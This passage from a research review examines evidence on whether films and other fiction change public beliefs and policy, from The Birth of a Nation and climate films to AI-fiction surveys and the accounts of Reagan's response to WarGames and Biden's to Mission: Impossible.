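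In the five weeks after the film arrived, the weekly chance of a lynching rose by 0.0011, roughly four times the average of 0.0003. Across 621 counties, that amounts to only three or four additional lynchings (0.0011 × 5 × 621 ≈ 3.4). The increase just misses statistical significance by the usual test (p = 0.06), and the similar result for race riots is much weaker (p = 0.30). Ang also assigned false arrival dates at random 500 times, and only two of those trials gave a larger increase in lynchings than the real dates. The timing is therefore hard to dismiss as chance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

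Ang needed another method for the Klan, which had disbanded in the nineteenth century and did not exist when the film opened. Counties that got the film were larger and more urban, which might have affected Klan recruitment anyway. He looked for something that helped to determine where the film went but had no other connection with the Klan, and chose whether a county already had a theatre in 1914. Economists call this an instrumental variable. The calculation is:

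effect of the film = gap in the share of counties with a Klan chapter ÷ gap in the share that showed the film

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after adjusting for population, literacy, newspapers and other differences between counties, having a theatre made a county 30 percentage points more likely to show the film and 20 points more likely to have a Klan chapter later. If theatres affected the Klan only by showing this film, the 20-point increase must come entirely from the 30 in every 100 counties where the theatre brought the film in. The estimated effect of the film in those counties is 20 ÷ 30, or about 67 percentage points.

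Ang estimated that showing *The Birth of a Nation* raised a county's chance of having a Klan chapter by 1930 by 66 percentage points. This is about twice the simple gap of 31 points between counties that had shown the film, 56 per cent of which had a chapter, and the others, 25 per cent of which did.

This result depends on the assumption that theatres had no other link to the Klan, which Ang tested in several ways. Before 1915, counties with theatres had no more race riots than similar counties without them. Theatres that opened too late to show *The Birth of a Nation* did not predict Klan chapters. Showings of *Mickey*, a hugely popular 1918 comedy, did not predict them either once he adjusted for showings of *The Birth of a Nation*. In Kansas, where the governor banned *The Birth of a Nation* until the mid-1920s, he found no significant relationship between theatres and the Klan.

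Kansas also gives reason for doubt, because the Klan could flourish without the film. Ang notes that the state's rate of Klan membership was 50 to 100 per cent higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, to show that Kansas was not unusually progressive. And since Kansas has only 105 counties, a test there could easily miss a moderate link between theatres and the Klan.

In *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”*, Kaestner (2023) rejects Ang's conclusions altogether. He calls the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise from 1919 and its collapse from 1925. By Ang's own account, membership stagnated until the Klan set up a Propagation Department in June 1920. The film probably made recruitment easier, but an effect of 66 points would leave little of the growth to attribute to the recruiters.

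*Reconciliation Narratives*, by Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, also used the film's screenings and found that the film made public language more patriotic and increased military enlistment. The paper argues that the film united white Northerners and Southerners against a common enemy.

Ang found no effect of the film on the Democratic vote, although the Democrats were then the more racially conservative party. By 1946, people in states where the film had been more widely available were less inclined to ban the Klan, but three decades of Klan activity could have caused that difference. To change voting, the film would have had to persuade large numbers of ordinary people, whereas a Klan chapter needed only a small group. William Simmons, who revived the Klan, advertised for members next to the film's showtimes in Atlanta.

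### Which films changed what people wanted done

Giving the audience someone to blame does not seem to be enough. *Amerika* had obvious villains, but viewers' opinions of the UN and of military spending did not change. *JFK* blamed powerful conspirators, and its viewers became less inclined to take part in politics. *The Day After Tomorrow* made villains of politicians who ignored scientists, yet 67 per cent of the Norwich audience said everybody was responsible for climate change and only 24 per cent blamed governments and world leaders. Lowe and colleagues asked that question only after the film, so they can't tell whether it made anyone more likely to blame politicians.

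The idea that a film needs to suggest something to do has better support. The injustice in *Just Mercy* points fairly directly to reform of the courts and prisons, and its viewers became more supportive of reform. *The Birth of a Nation* presented joining the Klan as the answer, and a real Klan was soon recruiting. In Norwich, 15 per cent of viewers wanted to act on climate change but said they didn't know enough about how, and fewer than 3 per cent planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. Most of the others who meant to act planned small changes in their own lives. On this evidence, a film about a dangerous AI company might make viewers want to act without making them support any particular law.

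Films may also change beliefs more when their subject is unfamiliar. In 2004 few Americans had heard that the climate might change abruptly, and Leiserowitz found that viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* were more likely to accept that idea. When *Don't Look Up* came out, Americans had argued about climate change for another 17 years, largely along party lines, and the film may have alienated Republicans. Opinions on Soviet power were also long established when ABC showed *Amerika*. The experiments on satellite security and science funding fit this pattern.

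These comparisons are fragile because the films differ in many ways and researchers used different methods. Adams surveyed people before and after the broadcasts of *The Day After* and *Amerika* and found almost no change for either. Leiserowitz's evidence that *The Day After Tomorrow* raised support for climate policy comes from comparing viewers with non-viewers, so self-selection may have inflated the apparent effect. The difference between the findings on the nuclear and climate films may therefore partly reflect the methods used.

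## Experiments and surveys on AI fiction and attitudes to AI

Results about nuclear war, the climate or the Ku Klux Klan apply to AI only by analogy, but some researchers have studied AI fiction directly. They mostly asked whether people support or fear AI, and rarely asked who people think builds it or whether they think anyone could stop it. Many of the studies predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Before then, most people knew AI from voice assistants and films.

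### "Killer robots" and devoted fans

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and people who favour the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this charge in a 2018 experiment, which they describe for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they judged the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

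Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With 500 people in each half, the experiment would probably not have detected an effect of the reminder smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/500)), so the reminder may have had a small effect.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the most devoted fans, those who answered questions about films first were even more opposed. Young and Carpenter randomly chose who got the film questions first, so the questions probably caused this extra opposition, though a result from a small subgroup can be a fluke. Self-selection could explain why fans were more opposed even without answering those questions first.

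When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for wanting humans to make decisions about killing. Young and Carpenter take this as a sign that people fear the weapons themselves. This is fairly weak evidence, because people often don't know where their opinions came from.

### A whole film about a robot

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, is the closest study to a proper test of an AI film. The researchers randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with slight dementia befriends his service robot. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing, which makes the comparison fair.

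Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt they knew much better what a robot could do for elderly people. They scored a point higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 about 16 days later. The effects of the climate stories had faded by the one-month follow-up, but this measure was easier to influence. One of its statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the film shows a robot doing chores.

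The film had no clear effect on whether students would use such a robot or get one for a relative. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher immediately afterwards and 0.12 higher two weeks later. The confidence interval for the first difference is roughly −0.3 to 0.7. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any effect size below 0.75, which is three times the average for screen and audio stories.

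Appel and colleagues give more weight to an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their values, and those students were more willing to use them. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so a student who already liked robots could have scored high on clarity, fit and willingness to use them. The questions about fit also overlap with the questions about use. The estimate of the film's overall effect avoids these problems, and it was close to zero. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a robot better may have put some students off.

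*Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology and human hubris might have turned viewers against robots. They also cite a reason to expect weaker effects from science fiction. In experiments by David Rapp and others, people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less often when the story had a fantastic setting than when it had an ordinary one. Most of the stories behind the average effects described earlier had ordinary settings, so those averages may overestimate the effect of a film about Skynet. The overestimate may be smaller for a film like *Ex Machina*, which is set in a world almost identical to the viewer's own.

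### Pictures from films

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested how images from AI films, shown on their own, affect support for AI. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly varied the text and images that came with it. The text said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. Participants saw images of voice assistants, real robots or menacing film AIs (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film), or no images. They then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

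The pictures had no significant effect on their own. The text had a small effect. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41 (effect size 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence.

The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence with the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. This gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3. Still, text and picture matched in both of these groups, and the overall test of text and picture combinations was significant. Bingaman and colleagues suggest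 that people needed the sentence to know what to conclude from the picture. A film usually provides both, so its effect could be closer to that of the matching pairs.

This study tested the effect of vivid images more than of stories, since a logo and a still photograph have no plot for people to become absorbed in. Most Americans had probably already seen a Terminator, too. The study also measured whether people wanted a ban, which is a policy preference rather than a belief about whether AI development can be controlled.

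Stories can also change which dangers people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), one group read stories about medical AI, a second also discussed them interactively, and a control group did neither. Participants then described possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. In the control group, 79 per cent of the answers were about damage to health, loss of services or privacy. To measure how widely the answers were spread, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

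H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of answers in each type. Entropy is easier to interpret as 2 to the power H, the number of equally common types that would give the same spread. Entropy was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among readers and 3.70 among those who also discussed the stories, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 types. Political and civic harms came up only in the discussion group. Entropy doesn't measure how likely or serious people thought the harms were, but the result suggests that fiction followed by discussion may broaden people's ideas about AI more than fiction alone.

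### What science fiction viewers think of AI

Surveys can cover years of viewing, which no experiment has done for AI films. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used the same March 2020 sample and surveyed 1,205 of those people again about six months later.

Respondents first said what came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, while 48 per cent said something general such as "robots" or "computers". People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger or as progress. Those who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive of AI as everyone else. A first thought is a crude measure, but these answers give little sign that film villains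 dominated how Americans thought about AI in 2020.

How often people watched science fiction was not clearly related to their support for AI in March, and it did not predict a change in support by the autumn. Among people who regularly followed technology news, however, Brewer and colleagues' model predicted a support score of 2.89 out of 4 for frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who seldom watched it. Among frequent viewers, the predicted score was lower for those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues (1.77) than for those who seldom did (2.65).

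The researchers' explanation is that news about AI was mostly positive and made the friendly film machines seem more plausible, while people preferred to talk about the frightening ones. That could be right, but the researchers did not record the conversations. All the combined effects together explained less than one per cent of the variation in support. The predictions are also for extreme cases, since probably few people both watched science fiction and discussed technology nearly every day.

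Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. About 19 per cent thought AI could take over the world, and 51 per cent thought it could replace human jobs. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs, but so were people who learned about it from the news.

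People's beliefs were more closely related to whether they thought the entertainment was realistic. Of the people with a clear view about AI's future, 83 per cent of those who found the entertainment realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also less likely to say that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance. Nader and colleagues report that this group was more likely to expect an AI takeover, but the evidence is weak. The published counts give 24 per cent against 19 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups of 455 and 175 people. The paper's statistically significant result may come from a test that also included people with no opinion about realism.

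In the same survey, 35 per cent of people thought the *Terminator* films portrayed AI realistically and 49 per cent thought they did not. *Black Mirror*, a series of mostly dark stories about technology, was rated realistic by the most people, at 57 per cent. Cause and effect are especially hard to tell apart with this kind of question, because somebody who already expects a machine takeover has good reason to call a film about one realistic.

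*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. People who watched science fiction nearly every day scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of support for AI art than people who seldom watched it. They also believed more strongly, by 0.21 points, that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. A single scale from "likes AI" to "fears AI" would have hidden one of these results or cancelled out both.

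*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reported preliminary findings that people who had seen more robot films liked robots more. Three films that contributed to this pattern, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, have sympathetic robots.

| Study | Subject of the question | People who watched more science fiction or robot films |
|---|---|---|
| Good Authority (Young and Carpenter) | Autonomous weapons | More opposed, among devoted fans |
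| *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* | Robots in general | More positive |
| Brewer and colleagues, 2020 survey | Developing, funding and banning AI | No clear difference |
| Brewer and colleagues, 2022 survey | Support for AI art | More supportive |
| Brewer and colleagues, 2022 survey | Harm to artists | More convinced of it |

### Why these surveys can't show what films did

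Frequent viewers of science fiction don't differ from other people in the same direction on most questions, as we would expect if the genre taught one lesson about AI. One explanation is that films affect opinion only when a real technology looks like the one on screen. Armed robots resemble the Terminator, for example, but image generators don't resemble any famous film villain. However, the table would look much the same if films had no effect. People who love new technology may watch more science fiction and also welcome AI art, and people who know more about AI may be more aware of what it could do to artists.

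Brewer and colleagues found some support for this second explanation, because frequent viewers held stronger opinions about AI art in general. People who followed technology news showed the same combination of more support and more worry. An interest in technology could explain all of these results, though the researchers adjusted for news use when they estimated the link with science fiction.

Interviewing the same people twice, as in the 2020 survey, removes some of the difficulty but can't detect influence from before the first interview. Cultivation theory could therefore be true even though viewing did not predict change in the six months between interviews.

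The questions about viewing are also vague. "Science fiction" includes HAL, the helpful android Data and hundreds of films with no AI in them. If menacing machines lower support and friendly ones raise it, the two effects can cancel out when a question covers the whole genre. Researchers could test a belief about controlling AI more directly by asking people which AI films they had seen and coding each film for whether a lone inventor builds the machine.

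Both *Artists or art thieves?* and Young and Carpenter's study contain a randomized experiment as well as a survey. In *Artists or art thieves?*, some people read a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" by a new image generator. The tweet lowered their support for AI art by 0.28 points compared with people who read no tweet, and the drop was larger among people who watched more science fiction. Science fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's study also reacted more strongly to a reminder. Years of science fiction may leave people with ideas about AI that a later message can bring to mind. But only one of the four messages about AI art had a larger effect on people who watched more science fiction, so that result could be a coincidence.

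Newer surveys have not solved these problems. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more of them were using AI, and that their greatest worry was unintended consequences. It does not settle whether media exposure caused these views. Negi (2026), an exploratory study of science fiction cinema and attitudes to AI among students at one Indian university, calls for research that follows people over time.

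The 2020 survey results are now dated. Most respondents had never had a long conversation with an AI system or seen one write a program, so more of what they knew about AI came from films. Viewers today can compare a film with AI systems they have used, which may make them harder to mislead about what AI can do. But people learn very little from using a chatbot about whether governments could stop a company from building a better one.

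### Articles, videos and talks about extinction

Since 2023, researchers have tested non-fiction warnings about AI more often than films. Their results show how much a direct argument can change people's beliefs about AI risk, which is useful to compare with the effect of a film that only implies an argument.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after seeing the material. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

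The group also reported that "awareness" rose in 40 per cent of participants, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. This measure counts only rises, so the figure would probably be above zero even if the articles and videos had no effect. The group found no increase in support for military involvement in AI development.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, as critics often say. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in their study, stories of existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. It adds that the warnings could still affect what institutions fund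 or regulate. An audience frightened by *The Terminator* may likewise go on caring about privacy and jobs.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions.

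The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median went from 50 to 70 per cent, which sounds more dramatic but partly reflects the survey's wide answer categories. In fact 54 of the 89 people chose the same category both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People who knew less about the subject changed more:

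| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row depends on two people, so it isn't good evidence that the event reassured experts. The other rows fit the experiments on science funding and satellites, in which people also changed more on subjects they knew less about.

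The study had no random assignment and no comparison group that answered the questions without hearing the talk. The audience had chosen an event about extinction and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median estimate in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase across all respondents would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who had just given the talk and was also an author of the study, though the survey was anonymous.

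The Harvard survey also shows how easily research on risk can miss beliefs about control. Respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This is sensible for measuring fear of unrestricted development, but it leaves out whether respondents thought anyone could restrict it. Someone who left the hall convinced that a treaty would work could give the same answer as someone who left convinced that it was hopeless.

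### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people an AI film and then measured a control belief.

The closest recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used articles rather than fiction. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read a packet of articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. One statement used to measure their views was that humans might no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Believing this is related to, but different from, believing that companies can't be stopped from building such AI.

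After reading the articles, people were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers reported Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the answers are if views changed than if they didn't. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

Another weakness of that result is that people responded to different statements about losing control before and after reading. If the later statements were easier to agree with, agreement would have risen even if nobody changed their mind, and if they were harder, they could have hidden a real change. The result for safety testing has the same problem. Four other groups read neutral articles and answered the same surveys. Subtracting their change would have removed most of the problem, but the reported test used only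 the 97 people who read the warnings.

A better experiment could copy the design of the *Robot and Frank* study, but use *Ex Machina*, ask about each control belief separately, and repeat the questions a month later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect of 0.24, researchers would need about 270 people in each group. For an effect of 0.16, they would need more than 600 in each group, about 20 times as many as watched each film in the study by Appel and colleagues.

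## Reports of leaders and campaigners moved by films

A film could change policy by influencing one powerful viewer, such as a president, without changing public opinion. Even an experiment with 600 people in each group would miss this effect. The best-known reports concern Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames* and *The Day After* in 1983, and Joe Biden, who in 2023 watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Judging such a report requires checking each step from the screening to the policy, and whether the policy would have come anyway.

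### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs President Reagan's response to the film from interviews with participants and documents in his presidential library. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The following Wednesday he met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and described the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen.

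Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan "the problem is much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that led 15 months later to NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of computers and communications. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington".

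Government records confirm the beginning and end of this chain of events. The Reagan Library's list of Reagan's film screenings includes *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, and the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is dated 17 September 1984. The steps in between are less certain. On 7 September 1983 a CIA official circulated a draft of the directive, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a note on its origin. Kenneth deGraffenreid, who worked for the National Security Council, had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and discussed a draft from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications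 and protects American ones.

The timing fits Kaplan's account, but the note doesn't mention the film or Vessey. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the NSA's own historian, Johnson (1999), instead credits deGraffenreid and a few colleagues, who wanted a larger role for the NSA and worried about Soviet interception of American communications. Johnson's list of causes is not fully reliable either. It includes the exposure of John Walker, who sold American codes to the Soviet Union, but the authorities arrested Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

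The government would probably have rewritten the 1977 directive even without *WarGames*. Johnson also describes years of earlier work. In a 1972 test, attackers at a distant terminal took control of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system. The NSA asked for 67 staff positions in computer security for 1975 and got none, but by January 1981 the Defense Department had a computer security centre. Reagan had already shown an interest in the wider subject in 1982, when he endorsed a programme to buy secure telephones.

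*WarGames* may have affected the content of the new directive. A CIA official noted that the draft's scope had changed significantly because it covered computers as well as telecommunications. The final text gave priority to computers connected to communications lines, which is the kind of connection the boy in the film uses to break in. This is consistent with Reagan's question about the film having had an influence, although the NSA had its own reasons to add computers. The film most likely brought a problem specialists already knew about to the president's attention, which made it easier for them to get a decision.

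One of those specialists, Willis Ware, had also helped with the film. Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers. When the screenwriters asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. Kaplan adds that the directive's main author, Donald Latham, was an old friend of Ware's. Reagan saw a real expert's warning in fictional form and then asked another expert to check it. Like a careful viewer of fiction, he took a question from the film without treating the film as evidence for the answer.

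*WarGames* is also a film about AI. In it, generals put a machine in charge of launching missiles, and the machine cannot distinguish a game from a war. But according to Kaplan, Reagan's question was about hackers. Even this unusually influential film seems to have led to no policy on the danger of giving a machine control of missiles.

The directive put the NSA in charge of securing computers throughout the government and gave it a role in advising private companies. Members of Congress did not want a spy agency doing that, and in 1987 they passed a law, promoted by Representative Jack Brooks, that took away much of this authority.

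### Reagan and *The Day After*

There is a better source for *The Day After*, because Reagan wrote down his reaction the day he watched it. He saw a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before it was broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983), Reagan called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

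By 18 November Reagan was planning how to use the film. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls it "anti-nuke" propaganda and says "we're going to take it over" and use it as an argument for existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz made that argument on ABC straight after the broadcast. Two days later, Overpeck reports, Reagan told the public that the film was "well-handled" but "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

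Reagan's memoir, written after he left office, makes the film sound more important. In Overpeck's summary of the memoir, the film showed Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he ordered faster research on missile defence when he realized that people in both countries' armed forces thought otherwise. The memoir repeats the phrase "greatly depressed", so it is not independent evidence of how he felt. The film also cannot have given him the idea of missile defence, because he had already announced that programme in March 1983. He kept insisting that new American missiles should go to Europe, and Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on his foreign policy.

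The film could have had a slower effect on Reagan. Its admirers sometimes connect it with the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles of the kind he was sending to Europe in 1983, but the treaty came four years after the film, when the Soviet Union had a new leader. Reagan also had other reasons to think about nuclear war in November 1983. On the same day that he wrote about taking over the film, he described a "most sobering" briefing on America's plan for nuclear war, which his military chiefs had been preparing since he asked for it in 1981. He also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them. That belief might well lead a president to negotiate, and nothing in the diary suggests that he got it from the film, which leaves the cause of its war vague.

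Reagan responded to the film much as the public did. It upset him, and he interpreted it to fit a policy he already supported. Unlike other viewers, he could tell millions of people what the film meant.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. It also told officials to create standards for testing AI and guidance for labelling AI-generated content. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story, mentioned that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

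This account comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. "If he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed implied that Biden was already worried. He was also describing Biden's view of the risks, and did not say whether Biden thought governments could stop a company from building such a machine.

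Boak and O'Brien described several other influences. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more, and he had questioned technology executives and campaigners. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Fake images and voices are a more obvious reason for labelling AI content than the Entity. The White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies that year, so the film may not explain the order's safety testing either, though testing might seem closer to its plot. Boak and O'Brien did not give the date of the screening, so it is unclear from their story whether it came before or after officials started work on the order.

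Other outlets turned the anecdote into a stronger claim. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner collected six more headlines, including one from AV Club saying that Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film. None of the six stories added anything about the order to the original report. A reader who saw them all might think the claim was well supported, but it rested on one remark by one aide. Drezner judged the film's role "modest at best", and guessed that the fake images had more effect on Biden and the film had more effect on Reed.

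Nobody has reported anything like Vessey's assignment here, such as Biden asking a question or an official acting differently because of the film. The order lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it.

### The films nobody remembers

Reagan's question to Vessey is strong evidence that a film can lead a president to ask an expert about a danger and get an answer. Judging how often this happens also requires counting the films that had no such effect.

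The Reagan Library's list contains about 360 screenings over eight years. If as many as five of them had led to a policy, the rate would be about 1.4 per cent (5 ÷ 360). Reagan watched more films than the list shows, because it omits *The Day After*. The rate is also a little unfair to films, since it counts some that nobody would expect to affect national security, such as *Tootsie* and *Ferris Bueller's Day Off*. But Reagan also watched at least three films with military plots, none of which has become famous for changing policy: *Octopussy*, in which a rogue Soviet general plots a nuclear explosion; *Red Dawn*, about a Soviet-led invasion; and *Short Circuit*, about a military robot that comes to life and does not want to fight.

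Coincidence makes the problem worse. Governments make decisions about weapons and technology all the time, so a film on either subject will often precede a related decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders watch 1,000 films about some danger. Ten of the films cause a decision, and another 40 happen to precede decisions that officials would have made anyway. If journalists report all 50 cases as examples of a film's influence and ignore the other 950 films, readers will see 50 successes and no failures, even though only 1 per cent of the films caused a decision and four-fifths of the stories were wrong.

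A historian could get a better estimate by starting from the policies, for example by tracing the origin of every security directive Reagan signed and counting how many involved a film. She would have to look equally hard for other causes, which people writing about a film have less reason to do.

### Campaigners against autonomous weapons

Fiction might also influence policy through campaigners. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter, who later helped run the survey experiment on "killer robots", interviewed leading advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons and observed key campaign events. She found that science fiction shaped the setting in which these advocates worked, but had not made them activists.

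At United Nations talks in Geneva in May 2014, delegates from 87 countries heard 17 lawyers, roboticists and ethicists disagree about the weapons, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Carpenter photographed science fiction imagery at the meeting. Her references include a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", which recalls the title of the second *Terminator* film.

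In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from her research, Carpenter wrote that most of this framing came from the media and independent bloggers, and less from campaign groups. Campaigners sometimes used it too. In February 2014, the campaign website carried an article titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" by Mary Wareham, one of the campaign's leaders.

The same post reports that people who disagreed bitterly about the weapons could joke about the same films, which made their arguments less heated and reminded them that they had something in common. A survey of attitudes would not detect this effect. It could matter in negotiations between rival countries, where people have to keep talking to opponents they distrust. But Carpenter had no similar talks without the jokes for comparison, so she could not tell whether the jokes changed what anyone agreed to.

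The activists' accounts of their own motives also need some caution, because their opponents accused them of spreading science fiction, which gave them a reason to play down its influence. Carpenter's observations of meetings are less prone to this problem than her interviews, because she could see how people used the films without asking them to explain themselves.

### A documentary meant to create pressure

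*The AI Doc* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is a documentary made to build public pressure over AI. It is more like the articles and talks about extinction than like *Ex Machina*, because a documentary can tell viewers directly what is happening and what they should demand. Viewers also have more reason to treat it as evidence, so its errors or omissions could mislead them more.

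No published study appears to have measured the effect of *The AI Doc* on its audience's beliefs. Ticket sales and reviews cannot measure it, but an experiment like the one suggested above for *Ex Machina* could. Because this film is meant to create pressure, researchers should also check some weeks later whether viewers had contacted a politician or joined a campaign. A viewer who left the cinema angry at AI companies but sure that nobody could stop them might do neither.

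## Beliefs about a lone developer

The first of the three control beliefs is about who builds advanced AI. People who think one inventor builds it may expect that persuading or replacing him would make it safe, while those who think it takes thousands of employees, plus investors and suppliers, can see more ways to control development but also more people to convince. Without an experiment testing whether AI films affect this belief, the closest evidence is a count of what those films show and research on how news and other fiction affect whom people blame.

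### Who builds AI on screen

*Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found 142 that featured AI, released between 1920 and 2020. Of these, 86 had at least one identifiable creator of the AI, with 116 creators in all. The study was mainly about gender (only nine of the 116 were female), but it also recorded how films portrayed the creators and what kind of organization the AI came from.

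| What the films showed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Creator portrayed as a genius | 38 of 116 creators | 33% |
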